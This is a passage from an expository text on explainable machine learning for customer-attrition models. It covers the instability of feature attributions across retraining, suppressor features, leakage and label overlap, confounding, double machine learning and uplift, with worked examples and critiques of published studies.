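| Weights for songs and seconds | Contribution of songs | Contribution of seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| (−2, +1) | +4 | −2 | +2 |

Each map is faithful to its own model. In the last one, low listening time appears to protect against attrition. Accuracy can't show which model is better, and neither can a deletion test, because it would confirm that each model uses the columns its map highlights.

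The models differ only for unusual subscribers. If someone skips through many short clips, so that songs is +1 and seconds is −1, the first model lowers the logit by 1 and the second raises it by 1. If the service later added long podcasts, such subscribers would become common and the models would no longer be interchangeable.

In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, Swamy (2025) reports that she and her colleagues trained five LSTMs on student activity for each of four online courses, varying only the random starting weights. On the signal-processing course, all five were about 98% accurate. But when the researchers used CEM to explain the predictions for 100 students, the total time spent on videos in week 10 had an importance of 0.00 in one model and 0.34 in another. The share of videos that students replayed mattered in only two of the five models.

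Rerunning CEM on a single model changed the scores much less, so most of its variation came from differences between models. With LIME and SHAP, both the training run and the method's random sampling caused a lot of variation. The study does not show how much of the variation between models came from overlapping columns, but student logs have many such columns, such as the number of clicks on videos and the time spent watching them.

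*The Attribution Impossibility* tests the effect of retraining, using a well-known dataset of 569 breast tissue samples with 30 measurements each. The researchers trained 20 neural networks, ranked the measurements by average absolute SHAP value, and counted a pair of measurements as unstable if its order changed more than 10% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 87% were unstable. When the researchers repeated KernelSHAP on one network, 11% of pairs were unstable with 50 background samples and 4% with 200, so sampling noise explains little of the instability.

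Boosted trees did better, with 37% of pairs unstable. But each run also used a different split of the data. When the researchers kept the training and test data fixed, the share fell to 23%. A company with millions of logs may see less variation than a study with 569 samples, though more data would not settle which of two practically identical columns the model relies on.

### A theorem about rankings

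*The Attribution Impossibility*, dated May 2026, turns the problem into a theorem. It concerns rankings of features and defines three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's importance score for the first is higher.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it places one feature of every pair above the other, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.)

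According to the theorem, no ranking has all three properties if two models score some pair of features in opposite orders.

The proof is short. Suppose that the first model scores songs above seconds and the second scores seconds above songs. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. Putting songs first is therefore unfaithful to the second model, and putting seconds first is unfaithful to the first. The researchers verified the proof with the proof checker Lean.

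The proof relies mainly on the assumption that training can produce two models that rank two columns in opposite orders, and it doesn't mention correlation. The paper's argument for that assumption requires the columns to be interchangeable in the data as well as correlated. It also requires a training method that involves chance, treats the columns alike and doesn't give them exactly equal scores. Under these conditions, each order comes up half the time.

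Correlated columns can keep their order when their effects clearly differ, so the paper's subtitle is too broad when it says that no ranking can have all three properties "under collinearity". In the tissue data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, changed order in only 2%.

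It is unclear how large the difference between the two features' effects must be for their order to be stable. The paper reports two simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2. The order changed 48% of the time in one simulation and never in the other. When the difference was 1.0, the order was stable in both.

The paper also predicts how lopsided the scores become in boosted trees. If the first tree splits on songs, it uses up much of the information that seconds could have supplied, so the later trees, which correct its errors, tend to split on songs as well. In theory, songs then gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as seconds, where ρ is their correlation, or 5.3 times as many for ρ = 0.9. In simulations the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the imbalance is real but much smaller than the formula predicts. This imbalance is a further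 reason not to call the top feature of such a model the main driver of attrition.

### Grouping columns and averaging models

The simplest solution is to score songs and seconds together as "listening". Their contributions add up to +2 in all four models in the table of weights. The analyst must add the scores before taking absolute values, because otherwise the model with weights (−2, +1) would have a total of 6.

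A regular listener's activity on Tuesday is also often similar to their activity on Wednesday, so one model may use Tuesday's data and another Wednesday's. A map with one cell per week for each family of behaviours should vary less between training runs than one with hundreds of cells. A manager can't use the coarser map to find out whether songs or seconds matter more, but they can't learn that from the data anyway if the two columns are nearly identical.

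Reporting ties keeps the columns separate but gives up a complete ranking. The method that *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends, DASH, trains M models and averages each feature's importance over them. The analyst then computes

Z = |average difference between two features| / (s/√M),

where s is the standard deviation of the difference across models, and declares a tie if Z is below 1.96. The paper suggests at least 25 models for pairs that a smaller test has flagged.

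For the two measurements with a correlation of 0.98, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversed rankings from 45% to 30%. With 50 models the rate was zero, but this is probably an artefact. The study had only 50 models, so unless it used some of them more than once, it had only one possible group of 50 and no second group to compare it with. By the paper's own formula, reducing the rate for this pair to 5% would take about 120 models.

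Single models can still disagree about a pair that passes the test. The paper estimates the share of models that reverse the average order as Φ(−Z/√M), where Φ is the normal distribution function. For a pair that only just passes with 25 models, this gives Φ(−0.39), or 35%. The paper still describes the rankings of such pairs as stable. They may be stable for the average, but a company usually scores its customers with one model, which may well rank the pair the other way. The averaged map describes what the training procedure tends to produce. A team that wants to know why the deployed model flagged a customer needs that model's own map, preferably with a note about which cells vary between training runs.

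Another option is a training method that always arrives at the same model. For instance, a linear model trained with a penalty on the sum of its squared weights will divide the weight equally between two identical columns, because (−0.5, −0.5) has a smaller sum of squares than (−1, 0). The scores are then tied in every run and the theorem doesn't apply. But the even split comes from the penalty and isn't evidence about subscribers. Deleting one of the columns before training also gives a stable map, but in that case the analyst has chosen which column to keep.

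Swamy and her colleagues instead added slightly altered student logs, designed to mislead the model, to the training data. In the signal-processing course, the share of features that CEM rated as important fell from 18% to 5%, and the scores varied less between training runs. Some of the improvement may be superficial, since scores that are nearly always zero can't vary much. The technique didn't reliably help with LIME or SHAP, and in a small linear algebra course it made their scores more variable.

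### Nearly identical users

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the model and the method fixed and changed the input. They altered 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly, making changes too slight for a person to notice and keeping the predicted class the same. Some alterations were meant to move the bright area of the map, and one shifted it from a truck to a cloud above the truck.

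Random changes are more relevant to ordinary users, who don't try to mislead anyone. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel's brightness by 8 levels, on average fewer than 30% of the map's 1,000 brightest pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. However, the overall shape of the maps didn't change much. Neighbouring pixels probably swapped places in the ranking while the same object remained bright.

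When the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by approximately H·δ, where H is the table of second derivatives, which describe how the function bends. H is zero in a linear model, so the gradient map is the same for every user. In a curved model, each cell's slope can depend on every other cell, so small changes have more opportunity to add up when the input has many cells. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a single curved unit, g(w·x), but this is a poor example because its slopes are g′(w·x)·w_i. A change in x therefore makes all cells brighter or dimmer by the same factor and leaves their relative importance unchanged. The pattern can change only if the model combines several units.

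An invented model shows how this could happen with activity data. Its output is z = 1 − max(m, d), where m is a subscriber's weekly hours of music and d is their weekly hours of podcasts, so only the larger number affects z. The table compares two subscribers who differ by 12 minutes of podcasts a week. The baseline is a subscriber who listens to nothing, and each pair of scores lists music first.

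| | Music 2.0 hours, podcasts 1.9 hours | Music 2.0 hours, podcasts 2.1 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of leaving | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Slopes of the logit | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | −2 and 0 | 0 and −2.1 |
| Shapley values | −1.05 and −0.95 | −1.00 and −1.10 |

The first two methods highlight only music for one subscriber and only podcasts for the other. The gradients are correct, because the model responds to different inputs at these two points. Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the fragility to the network rather than the mapping method. But a retention team that sent one subscriber a playlist and the other a podcast would be acting on a difference of 12 minutes. Shapley values are steadier here because they also include the effect each kind of listening would have without the other.

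It is hard to say how common such jumps are in attrition models. Ghorbani and colleagues tested only images, and they found that maps of small images were more robust than maps of large ones. This suggests that the map of a log with a few hundred cells may be less fragile than the map of a photograph. But Dream11's log, with 13 measures over 360 days, has 4,680 cells, more than the 3,072 numbers in one of the small images. In intensive care, Yadav and Subbian saw maps change considerably between predictions five minutes apart, but the patients' condition may have changed too.

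A company can measure how much its maps change between similar inputs in its own data. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* adds noise to an input and averages the distance between the original importance scores and the new ones. For activity logs, comparing realistic, similar logs is better than adding noise. An analyst could move one session to the following day, or find pairs of real users with similar logs and nearly equal predictions, and count how many of the ten brightest cells each pair of maps shares.

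### How experts choose between maps

When maps conflict, someone who knows the business or the course may have to decide which to believe. Swamy and colleagues tested how well this works in a 2023 study. After five pilot interviews, they showed explanations of pass-or-fail predictions to 21 university teachers in technical subjects. Each teacher saw three charts of the most important features for each of two courses, without being told which method produced each chart. One chart came from LIME and one from SHAP. The researchers made the third deliberately wrong by taking a counterfactual method's results and presenting signs of passing as signs of failing, and vice versa. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of teachers.

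| Course | Trusted LIME most | Trusted SHAP most | Trusted the wrong chart most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional programming, partly taught in class | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Functional programming, fully online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 9 | 0 | 2 |

For the online programming course, 40% of the teachers preferred the wrong chart, and for numerical analysis 45.5% did. Over all four courses, the teachers picked it 12 times out of 42, and guessing would have given about 14. There is little sign that they could recognise it, although with only 10 or 11 people per course the exact percentages mean very little. The researchers also recruited participants largely through their own networks.

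Only three of the 21 teachers chose the same method for both courses. This is weak evidence of inconsistency. The charts carried no method names and the researchers shuffled their order, so the teachers couldn't have followed a method from one course to the next. The favourites also differed sharply between courses. If each teacher had chosen independently with the frequencies in the table, about four would have chosen the same method twice.

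Swamy and colleagues think the teachers trusted whichever chart matched their existing beliefs. This is plausible and, if true, would make expert approval a poor test of a map. But their evidence is weak. Before seeing the charts, the teachers named the features they expected to matter, and these agreed with the chart they later trusted in only 26% of cases.

After seeing a summary of the results, over 85% of the teachers still proposed at least one change to a course, such as spreading out the exercises or shortening the videos. The researchers treat this as a sign that the explanations are useful. But experienced teachers can probably suggest improvements in response to almost any chart, and the study had no group that saw only wrong charts. No one tried out the proposed changes either.

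In one of the newer reader studies in Swamy's thesis, 114 university students compared charts and text based on standard methods with explanations that a language model had written from the same kind of scores. They preferred the language model's explanations about 90% of the time. Clearer writing may help students act on an explanation, but it can also make an unstable map as persuasive as a stable one.

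In another study, fifteen learning scientists considered imaginary students about whom two teaching assistants, or two equally accurate models, gave different reasons for concern. As the reasons conflicted more, the scientists trusted the models less, but their trust in the assistants hardly changed. Several said that people can reasonably disagree, but that disagreement between models means something is wrong with the models. That is a misunderstanding for models like the ones with different weights on songs and seconds, because both can be equally accurate and both maps correct. Some of the scientists still based their plans for helping a student on reasons from a model they had just said they didn't trust.

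## Association: what a map of the model says about the users

A retention team will usually want to learn something about its users from a map of an attrition model, such as whether people who use the forum leave less often. Even a map that is faithful and stays the same when the analyst retrains the model may not show this, because a model can rely on a feature that has no association with attrition and ignore one that has a strong association.

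Many researchers mistake explanations of a model for findings about the data. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business papers that explained a model with SHAP or LIME. They found that 42% of the papers used the explanations to draw conclusions about the data, and another 15% used wording that readers could take that way. One paper, for example, concluded from a feature's large SHAP values that customers with high values of that feature were more likely to leave.

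### Bright cells without an association

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues gave a simple example of a feature that a model needs although it has no association with the outcome. It translates easily to activity logs. Suppose that a user's logins are the sum of their personal interest in a site, g, and a seasonal effect, s, which is the same for everyone in a given week. Total site traffic equals s. People leave when their interest is low, whatever the season. If every quantity is measured from its average, the best score is

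z = −(logins − traffic) = −(g + s − s) = −g.

The table shows four kinds of user, all equally common. The two with low interest leave.

| User | Interest g | Season s | Logins | Traffic | Score z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen, busy week | +1 | +2 | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| Bored, busy week | −1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Keen, quiet week | +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Bored, quiet week | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | +1 |

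The bored user in a busy week logs in more than the keen user in a quiet week, so logins alone would rank them wrongly. Subtracting traffic corrects the ranking. But half the users leave in busy weeks and half leave in quiet ones, so traffic by itself does not predict who will leave. Traffic is a suppressor feature, an input that is not itself associated with the outcome but that the model uses to cancel noise in another input.

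The slopes are −1 for logins and +1 for traffic, so the two are equally bright on a saliency map. A map of contributions can mislead even more. For the bored user in a busy week, logins contribute −1 and traffic +2 relative to an average user, so a reader might conclude that busy weeks drive people away.

A deletion test would not expose the mistake, because the model's accuracy depends on traffic. Replacing traffic with its average raises the mean squared error of the score from 0 to 4. A new linear model trained on logins alone has an error of 0.8, little better than the 1.0 from giving every user the same score. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that deletion tests therefore make methods that highlight suppressors look faithful. They also write that suppressors are widespread in real data, but they support this with examples rather than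 measurements. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and a model uses age to adjust for the normal rise in blood pressure as people get older.

### Methods that highlight suppressors

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) tested a range of methods on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 images of 64 pixels. The signal that identified the class was in the two left corners, and a distracting pattern was in the two top corners. The top right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a model could use it to remove the distracting pattern from the top left corner.

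The researchers trained linear classifiers and measured how often each map ranked a random class-related pixel above a random unrelated one. Guessing would score 0.5. Even when the classifiers were nearly perfect, LIME scored only about 0.6, as did permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much worse the predictions become. SHAP did moderately well, and the best methods scored close to 1.

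One of the best methods, which Haufe and colleagues had proposed in 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between that column and the model's score:

a_j = Cov(x_j, z).

In the example with logins and traffic, this gives −1 for logins and 0 for traffic.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives importance scores for a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance all highlight the suppressor, and its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains squared inputs, which is wrong for a linear model, but the correct score, the weight times the difference from the baseline, is also nonzero for the suppressor.

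These results do not make the covariance map a better map of the model, because it leaves traffic dark even though the model's predictions depend on traffic. The covariance map may also show little about individual users. In the 2021 tests, the two best methods for single images produced maps that closely matched their overall maps and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the correction to non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear model around one example, as LIME does, and then regresses each column on that linear model's output, using similar examples from the training data. In a simulation with three columns, gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP all gave the suppressor substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. However,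 the proof uses correlations from the whole population. In a very small neighbourhood the columns are nearly uncorrelated, so the correction disappears.

### Whether such a map is wrong

One reply is that traffic should be bright because the model uses it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right kind of Shapley value depends on the purpose. It calls Shapley values true to the model if the method draws missing values independently of the known ones, and true to the data if the method preserves the dependence between columns.

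They tested both on a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from independent draws. This was guaranteed, because in a linear model a Shapley value based on independent draws is exactly how much the score falls when the feature is set to its average. In another test, they simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Draws that preserved the links between genes identified more of the 40, because they assigned importance to relevant genes that the model had left out in favour of similar ones.

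The reply is correct about reliance, but it is easy to misunderstand. In a real busy week, logins rise along with traffic and the score stays the same, because the model uses traffic only to remove its influence on logins. Haufe and colleagues make a similar point about protected characteristics. A bright cell for age may mean that a model treats older people differently, or that it removes an effect of age from another column. This ambiguity is another reason to audit the model's errors, as the TimeSHAP paper does for older bank clients.

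The phrase "true to the data" is too strong. If interest and season follow normal distributions with the same variances as in the table, draws that respect the link still give traffic +0.6 and logins +0.4 for the bored user in a busy week. Traffic gets credit because it is informative once the logins are known. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) goes further than Chen and colleagues and argues that these values are true to both the model and the data, but they are not true to the data for a reader who wants to know whether leaving rates differ with traffic.

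### Dark cells with an association

A model can also ignore a feature that is strongly associated with attrition, because another column contains the same information. If a model of a music service uses seconds of listening and not the number of songs played, the number of songs will be dark on a faithful map, even though people who play few songs may leave much more often.

Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) show both kinds of mismatch in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, using one simulation with five features and 10,000 observations. Features 1 and 2 were near copies of each other and were unrelated to the outcome. Features 3 and 4 were also near copies of each other, and they computed the outcome from features 4 and 5. A linear model predicted the outcome almost perfectly.

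Permutation importance missed feature 3, presumably because the model relied mostly on feature 4. It also highlighted features 1 and 2, because the model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. This term is almost zero in real data, where the two features are nearly equal, but shuffling one of them broke the cancellation and made the predictions worse. Two counters that record the same page views could have the same effect in an attrition model.

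A redundant column can also become bright because the method runs the model on impossible inputs. *RelShap* (2026) describes a test in which a person's stage of life followed entirely from their age. KernelSHAP filled in the two independently, so 31.8% of its combinations were impossible, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" group. The more strongly the model reacted to such combinations, the more credit KernelSHAP gave to stage of life. Methods that try to avoid impossible combinations reduced the share of them to about 5% but did not eliminate the error.

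Analysts can check an association without the attrition model by comparing how often users with high and low values of the feature leave. When the relationship is complicated, they can instead train a small model on that feature alone. In Ewald and colleagues' simulation, such one-feature models correctly identified features 3, 4 and 5. In the example with logins and traffic, the comparison would show no difference for traffic.

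A feature with no association of its own may be a suppressor, but it may instead matter only in combination with another feature. Suppose half of a service's users have a small plan and half a large one, half of each group are heavy users, and people leave when their plan doesn't fit their use. Plan and use are then unrelated, and leaving rates are the same for both plans and for light and heavy users, but plan and use together determine who leaves. If a bright feature shows no difference in leaving rates, the analyst should therefore look at combinations of features, and also check whether the feature is correlated with another input that does show a difference, as traffic is with logins.

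### Whether explanations recover known relationships

Ragodos and colleagues also tested whether explanations recover known relationships. They simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and used a linear rule to approve or reject them. A neural network predicted the decisions with 86% accuracy. They explained its predictions for 100 applicants and compared the explanations with the rule on three measures: the sign of each feature's effect, the ranking of the features, and the choice of the most important ones. SHAP did no better than random numbers on signs and rankings. LIME did better than SHAP on all three measures.

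They then created 100 datasets with between 3 and 100 features. Conditions were almost ideal, since the features were independent, the outcomes contained no noise and the models were 82% to 99% accurate. With more than 20 features, SHAP generally gave the correct sign less than half the time, and LIME did so about half the time.

The definition of a SHAP value helps explain the result for SHAP. In a linear model, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average. An applicant with fewer late payments than average therefore gets a positive score for late payments, even though late payments reduce the chance of approval. If a feature is equally likely to be above or below its average, even a perfect explanation of a perfect model will match the sign of the weight only half the time. The test mainly shows that people should not read a feature's contribution as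 its effect.

When Ragodos and colleagues divided each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average, the typical correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one rose from near 0 to about 0.6 on the loan data. More accurate models and independent features improved the results further. But even when a model's AUC was 0.99, the explanations did not fully recover the rule. When being married raised the chance of approval and also made a cosigner more likely, both methods almost never found the correct sign for marriage.

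The study compares explanations with the weights of a rule, which is a different standard from association. A suppressor has a real weight, so highlighting it would count as correct by that standard. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) describes a newer simulation that included pure noise features. Shapley plots of a random forest recovered a curved effect well but also showed effects for the noise features. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data and testing them by other means.

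### Leaks, label overlap and symptoms

Some associations are real in the training data but are of little use to a retention team. The most serious case is leakage, where the log contains information that did not exist at the time the model is supposed to make its prediction. Suppose staff change the category of a support ticket to "account closed" after a user leaves. A model trained on the final database will rely heavily on this category, but staff will not yet have made the change for current customers. The health-app study has a related problem with log length, since only users who completed the programme could have a log of 112 days.

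To find a leak, an analyst can check what the cell contained on the day of the prediction. The analyst can use dated backups to rebuild the log as it was then, and a sharp fall in the model's accuracy on the rebuilt logs suggests a leak.

Mufti and colleagues' study of car-wash bookings looks carefully designed, since it keeps the observation window separate from the target window. However, they write that they create a new record only when a new booking arrives. The number of days since the last booking should then be close to zero in every record, yet this feature ranked fourth by gain. They do not explain how it varied enough to be so useful.

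Label overlap occurs when a feature contains part of the definition of attrition. Suppose that leaving means having no activity from 1 to 30 June, but the log runs until 10 June. Anyone active in the first ten days of June therefore counts as having stayed. The number of days since the last login will be bright on the map because it covers ten of the thirty days that define the label. The analyst can detect this by checking whether any value of the feature determines the label by itself.

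Separate windows prevent this overlap but leave a subtler one. If a customer books at random times at an average rate of r bookings a day, the chance of no booking in the next 30 days is e^(−30r). This is 14% for someone who books every 15 days on average and 61% for someone who books every 60 days, although neither customer is leaving. Mufti and colleagues report that sparse engagement raises the risk of attrition, but the same pattern would appear even if no customer ever left. One check is whether the feature still predicts attrition when the label requires a longer silence. With a 120-day target window, the less frequent customer's chance of making no booking falls to 14%, while customers who have left remain silent.

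Features such as visits to a cancellation page, or `is_cancel` in the KKBox data, are symptoms of a decision to leave. They can help a team identify leavers, but they may appear too late for the team to respond, and they do not show why people decided to leave.

A behaviour that predicts attrition may be a symptom of a decision to leave that the user has already made. The analyst can partly test for this by ending the log two, four and eight weeks before the target window and comparing leaving rates again each time. If people visit the cancellation page only after making up their minds, the association should weaken as the gap grows. A behaviour that still predicts attrition eight weeks ahead could be an early symptom of a slow decision, or it could share a cause with attrition. Haufe and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where treating a symptom of a genetic condition may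 change a model's prediction without affecting the condition itself.

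## Cause: whether changing a highlighted feature would change attrition

When a retention team sees a bright cell and decides to act on it, the decision rests on a chain of premises:

1. The map reflects what the model's output depends on.
2. The model reflects an association that will also hold for future users.
3. The association exists because the feature affects whether people leave.
4. The company can change the feature itself.
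5. The change helps the users it reaches.

Each premise can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. Deletion tests and retraining help check the map and the model, and counting the users who actually left helps check the association. But these checks use records of what users did, so they do not show what would have happened if the company had treated the same users differently.

### A bug that seems to keep users

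Suppose a service has 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Heavy users run into more bugs because they spend more time in the product, and they also leave less often.

| Users | Number | Left | Share who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, met a bug | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| Heavy, met no bug | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Light, met a bug | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Light, met no bug | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| All who met a bug | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |
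| All who met no bug | 1,000 | 340 | 34% |

Encountering a bug raises the share of users who leave by 5 percentage points in both groups. Overall, though, users who encountered a bug left less often, because most of them were heavy users, who leave less often. Statisticians call this confounding. Heavy use affects both the chance of encountering a bug and the chance of leaving, so it creates an association between the two that doesn't come from the effect of bugs on users.

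A model with data on bugs but not on usage will learn the overall departure rates for users with and without bugs. Its map will correctly show that a bug lowers the predicted risk, and retraining will give the same map. The association is real and may predict next month's departures well. But fixing every bug would cut departures from 550 to 500, and giving every user a bug would raise them to 600. Features that are symptoms of a decision to leave are misleading in a similar way.

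Adding a column for usage would correct the map in this example, but other confounders may not be in an activity log. The log can record how often someone uses a product, but not how much they need it or whether a competitor has just made them an offer.

### A simulated company with known causes

With real users, nobody knows the true effect of changing each feature, so it is hard to tell how far a map is from the true effects. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Scott Lundberg (who had introduced SHAP) and two colleagues, uses 10,000 simulated subscribers instead. The researchers trained boosted trees on eight recorded features to predict who would renew, so a positive score favours staying. They withheld from the model two other variables that affected renewal, how much customers needed the product and how many bugs they met.

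| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Reason for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional economy | Positive | Positive, about right | None |
| Discount | Small, positive | Negative | Customers with little need got larger discounts |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Customers with more need used the product more and reported more bugs |
| Ad spend | None | Positive | Ad spend followed usage and recent upgrades |
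| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, too small | Other interactions got part of the credit |

Discounts, ad spend and reported bugs had the highest overall importance, and the scores were misleading for all three. A manager would probably notice that advice to add bugs was wrong, but advice to spend more on advertising sounds sensible, so the company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

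The published code shows why the discount had the wrong sign. Raising the discount from zero to its maximum of 50% adds 0.175 to the logit of renewal, while one extra unit of need, about one standard deviation, directly adds 1.26. The simulated company gives larger discounts to customers with less need, so the effect of need outweighs the effect of the discount.

The error for sales calls has a different cause. In the same code, each call adds 0.035 to the logit directly, 0.105 by increasing the customer's interactions with the company, and about 0.126 by increasing need. A model that also includes the number of interactions can attribute part of the call's effect to them. Dillon and colleagues trained a new model on sales calls alone, and its SHAP scores came much closer to the true effect. This worked because the simulation assigns calls at random. A real sales team chooses whom to call,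 so the scores from a model trained only on calls would also reflect the reasons for those choices.

### What double machine learning can repair

Dillon and colleagues also tried double machine learning, a method for estimating the average effect of one feature from ordinary records. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature from its possible confounders, and subtract the prediction from the actual value.
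2. Train a second model to predict the outcome from the same confounders, and subtract that prediction too.
3. Measure how the leftover part of the outcome changes with the leftover part of the feature.

If D̃ is what remains of the feature and Ỹ is what remains of the outcome, the estimated effect is

θ = Σ D̃·Ỹ / Σ D̃².

The invented bug data show how this removes the confounding. Based on usage, heavy users have a predicted 80% chance of a bug and a 14% chance of leaving, while light users have a 20% chance of a bug and a 41% chance of leaving.

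| Users | Bug minus prediction (D̃) | Average leaving rate minus prediction (Ỹ) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, met a bug | +0.2 | +0.01 |
| Heavy, met no bug | −0.8 | −0.04 |
| Light, met a bug | +0.8 | +0.04 |
| Light, met no bug | −0.2 | −0.01 |

In every row, the second number is 0.05 times the first, so the method recovers the true effect of 5 points.

In the simulated company, double machine learning corrected the result for ad spend. It found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85), because the data included both usage and the time since the last upgrade. It failed for discounts, estimating a large negative effect even with every other recorded feature as a control. The method can subtract only what the recorded features predict, and the data did not include customers' need for the product.

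Controlling for more features can make an estimate worse. If bugs make people use a product less, comparing users with the same later usage hides part of the harm from the bugs. Dillon and colleagues advise that, when in doubt, controlling for a feature is generally safer, because leaving out a confounder tends to produce false effects. But some controls also produce them. Suppose outages and billing errors are unrelated, and either can make a customer contact support. Among customers who contacted support, those who had no outage are more likely to have had a billing error. If billing errors drive away more people than outages do, an analyst who controls for support contacts could conclude that outages help keep customers.

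The estimated effect of a feature can depend on which other variables are controlled for. In *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, Gupta and Surendran (2025) applied double machine learning to retail records from 2019 to 2024. They estimated how sellers' failure to respond to customers affected sales, rather than attrition. When they controlled only for customers' negative perceptions, unresponsive sellers appeared to raise sales. When they also controlled for stock shortages and underperforming products, the estimated effect became negative, which they called the correct sign.

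Gupta and Surendran had no independent evidence of the true sign, only their expectation. An analyst who keeps adding controls until the answer looks reasonable will often get one that does, even if it is wrong. Poor responses from sellers may also cause negative perceptions, in which case controlling for those perceptions removes part of the effect. Before the analysis, the researchers had also reduced 64 columns to seven by deleting any that had a correlation above 0.3 with another column. This makes the data easier to model, but a strong confounder is usually correlated with the feature it confounds, so the step may have deleted the columns needed for the method to work.

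### What a company can change

The regional economy was the feature whose effect SHAP estimated about right in the simulation, but no subscription company can change it. A company also cannot directly change many cells of an activity log, such as whether a subscriber logs in on Tuesday. It can send a reminder, change the product or offer a discount, but each of these actions may also affect the subscriber in ways unrelated to logging in.

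Some interventions directly target a likely cause of attrition. *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* reports a 2011 field experiment at a cloud computing provider. Of 2,673 new customers, 366 received guidance on the basic features of the service. The guidance halved the number who left in the first week, and the customers who received it asked roughly a fifth fewer support questions. The drop in questions suggests that they had learned something, though personal attention might also have persuaded some to stay.

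When a company can only encourage a behaviour, it can randomise the encouragement. Suppose that an email raises the share of users who try a new feature from 20% to 30%, and lowers attrition from 15% to 14%. If the email works only by getting people to try the feature, dividing the two differences gives the effect of trying it:

(14% − 15%) / (30% − 20%) = −0.1,

or a 10-point fall in attrition among the people whom the email persuaded. Dillon and colleagues recommend this technique, called instrumental variables, for features that a company cannot assign directly. It depends heavily on the assumption that the email has no other effect on attrition.

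A trial at a South American mobile operator shows how badly that assumption can fail. Earlier research had found that customers who overspend on an unsuitable plan are more likely to leave, so helping them change plans seemed a promising way to keep them. Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher tested the idea in *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, with 64,147 customers who would have saved money on a larger plan in the previous three months. The operator phoned a random 54,089 of them, recommended a larger plan and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months. It did not contact the other 10,058.

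Over the next three months, 10.0% of the customers in the phone group left, compared with 6.4% of the control group, a difference of roughly 1,900 departures. The calls also led more customers to change plans, 9.6% compared with 6.5%. If the calls affected attrition only through plan changes, each change they caused would have had to raise the probability of leaving by an average of 3.6 / 3.05, or about 1.2. A probability can't rise by more than 1, so the calls must have driven people away in some other way.

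Ascarza and colleagues suggest two explanations. The call may have disturbed customers' inertia and prompted them to look at competitors, or it may have drawn their attention to how much they were overspending. Even customers who turned down the offer changed plans more often than the control group did, which supports the first explanation. The researchers doubt that contact alone was the cause, because another campaign by the same operator had no significant effect on attrition among customers who declined its offer. However, that campaign used text messages, which are easier to ignore than a phone call, and reached customers who rarely left anyway.

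The valid comparison is between everyone the operator phoned and the control group. Counting only the 828 customers who accepted the offer would make the campaign look successful, because 5.9% of them left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. But these customers chose to accept, and people who already planned to leave had little reason to accept.

The idea behind the campaign was also weak for these customers. In the control group, those who overspent by more than $60 a month left at the same rate (6.4%) as those who overspent by less. All of them overspent, so the trial could not compare them with customers on a suitable plan. Still, among people the operator could target, the amount of overspending did not identify those about to leave.

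### Risk and uplift

Even a useful action may help only some users. Uplift, unlike risk, measures how much an action helps users with a given log and profile, x:

uplift(x) = P(leave without the action | x) − P(leave with the action | x).

A positive value means the action helps keep users like x. The table gives invented figures for the same offer in four groups.

| 1,000 users in each group | Leave without the offer | Leave with the offer | Departures prevented |
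|---|---|---|---|
| Already signed with a competitor | 900 | 890 | 10 |
| Undecided | 400 | 280 | 120 |
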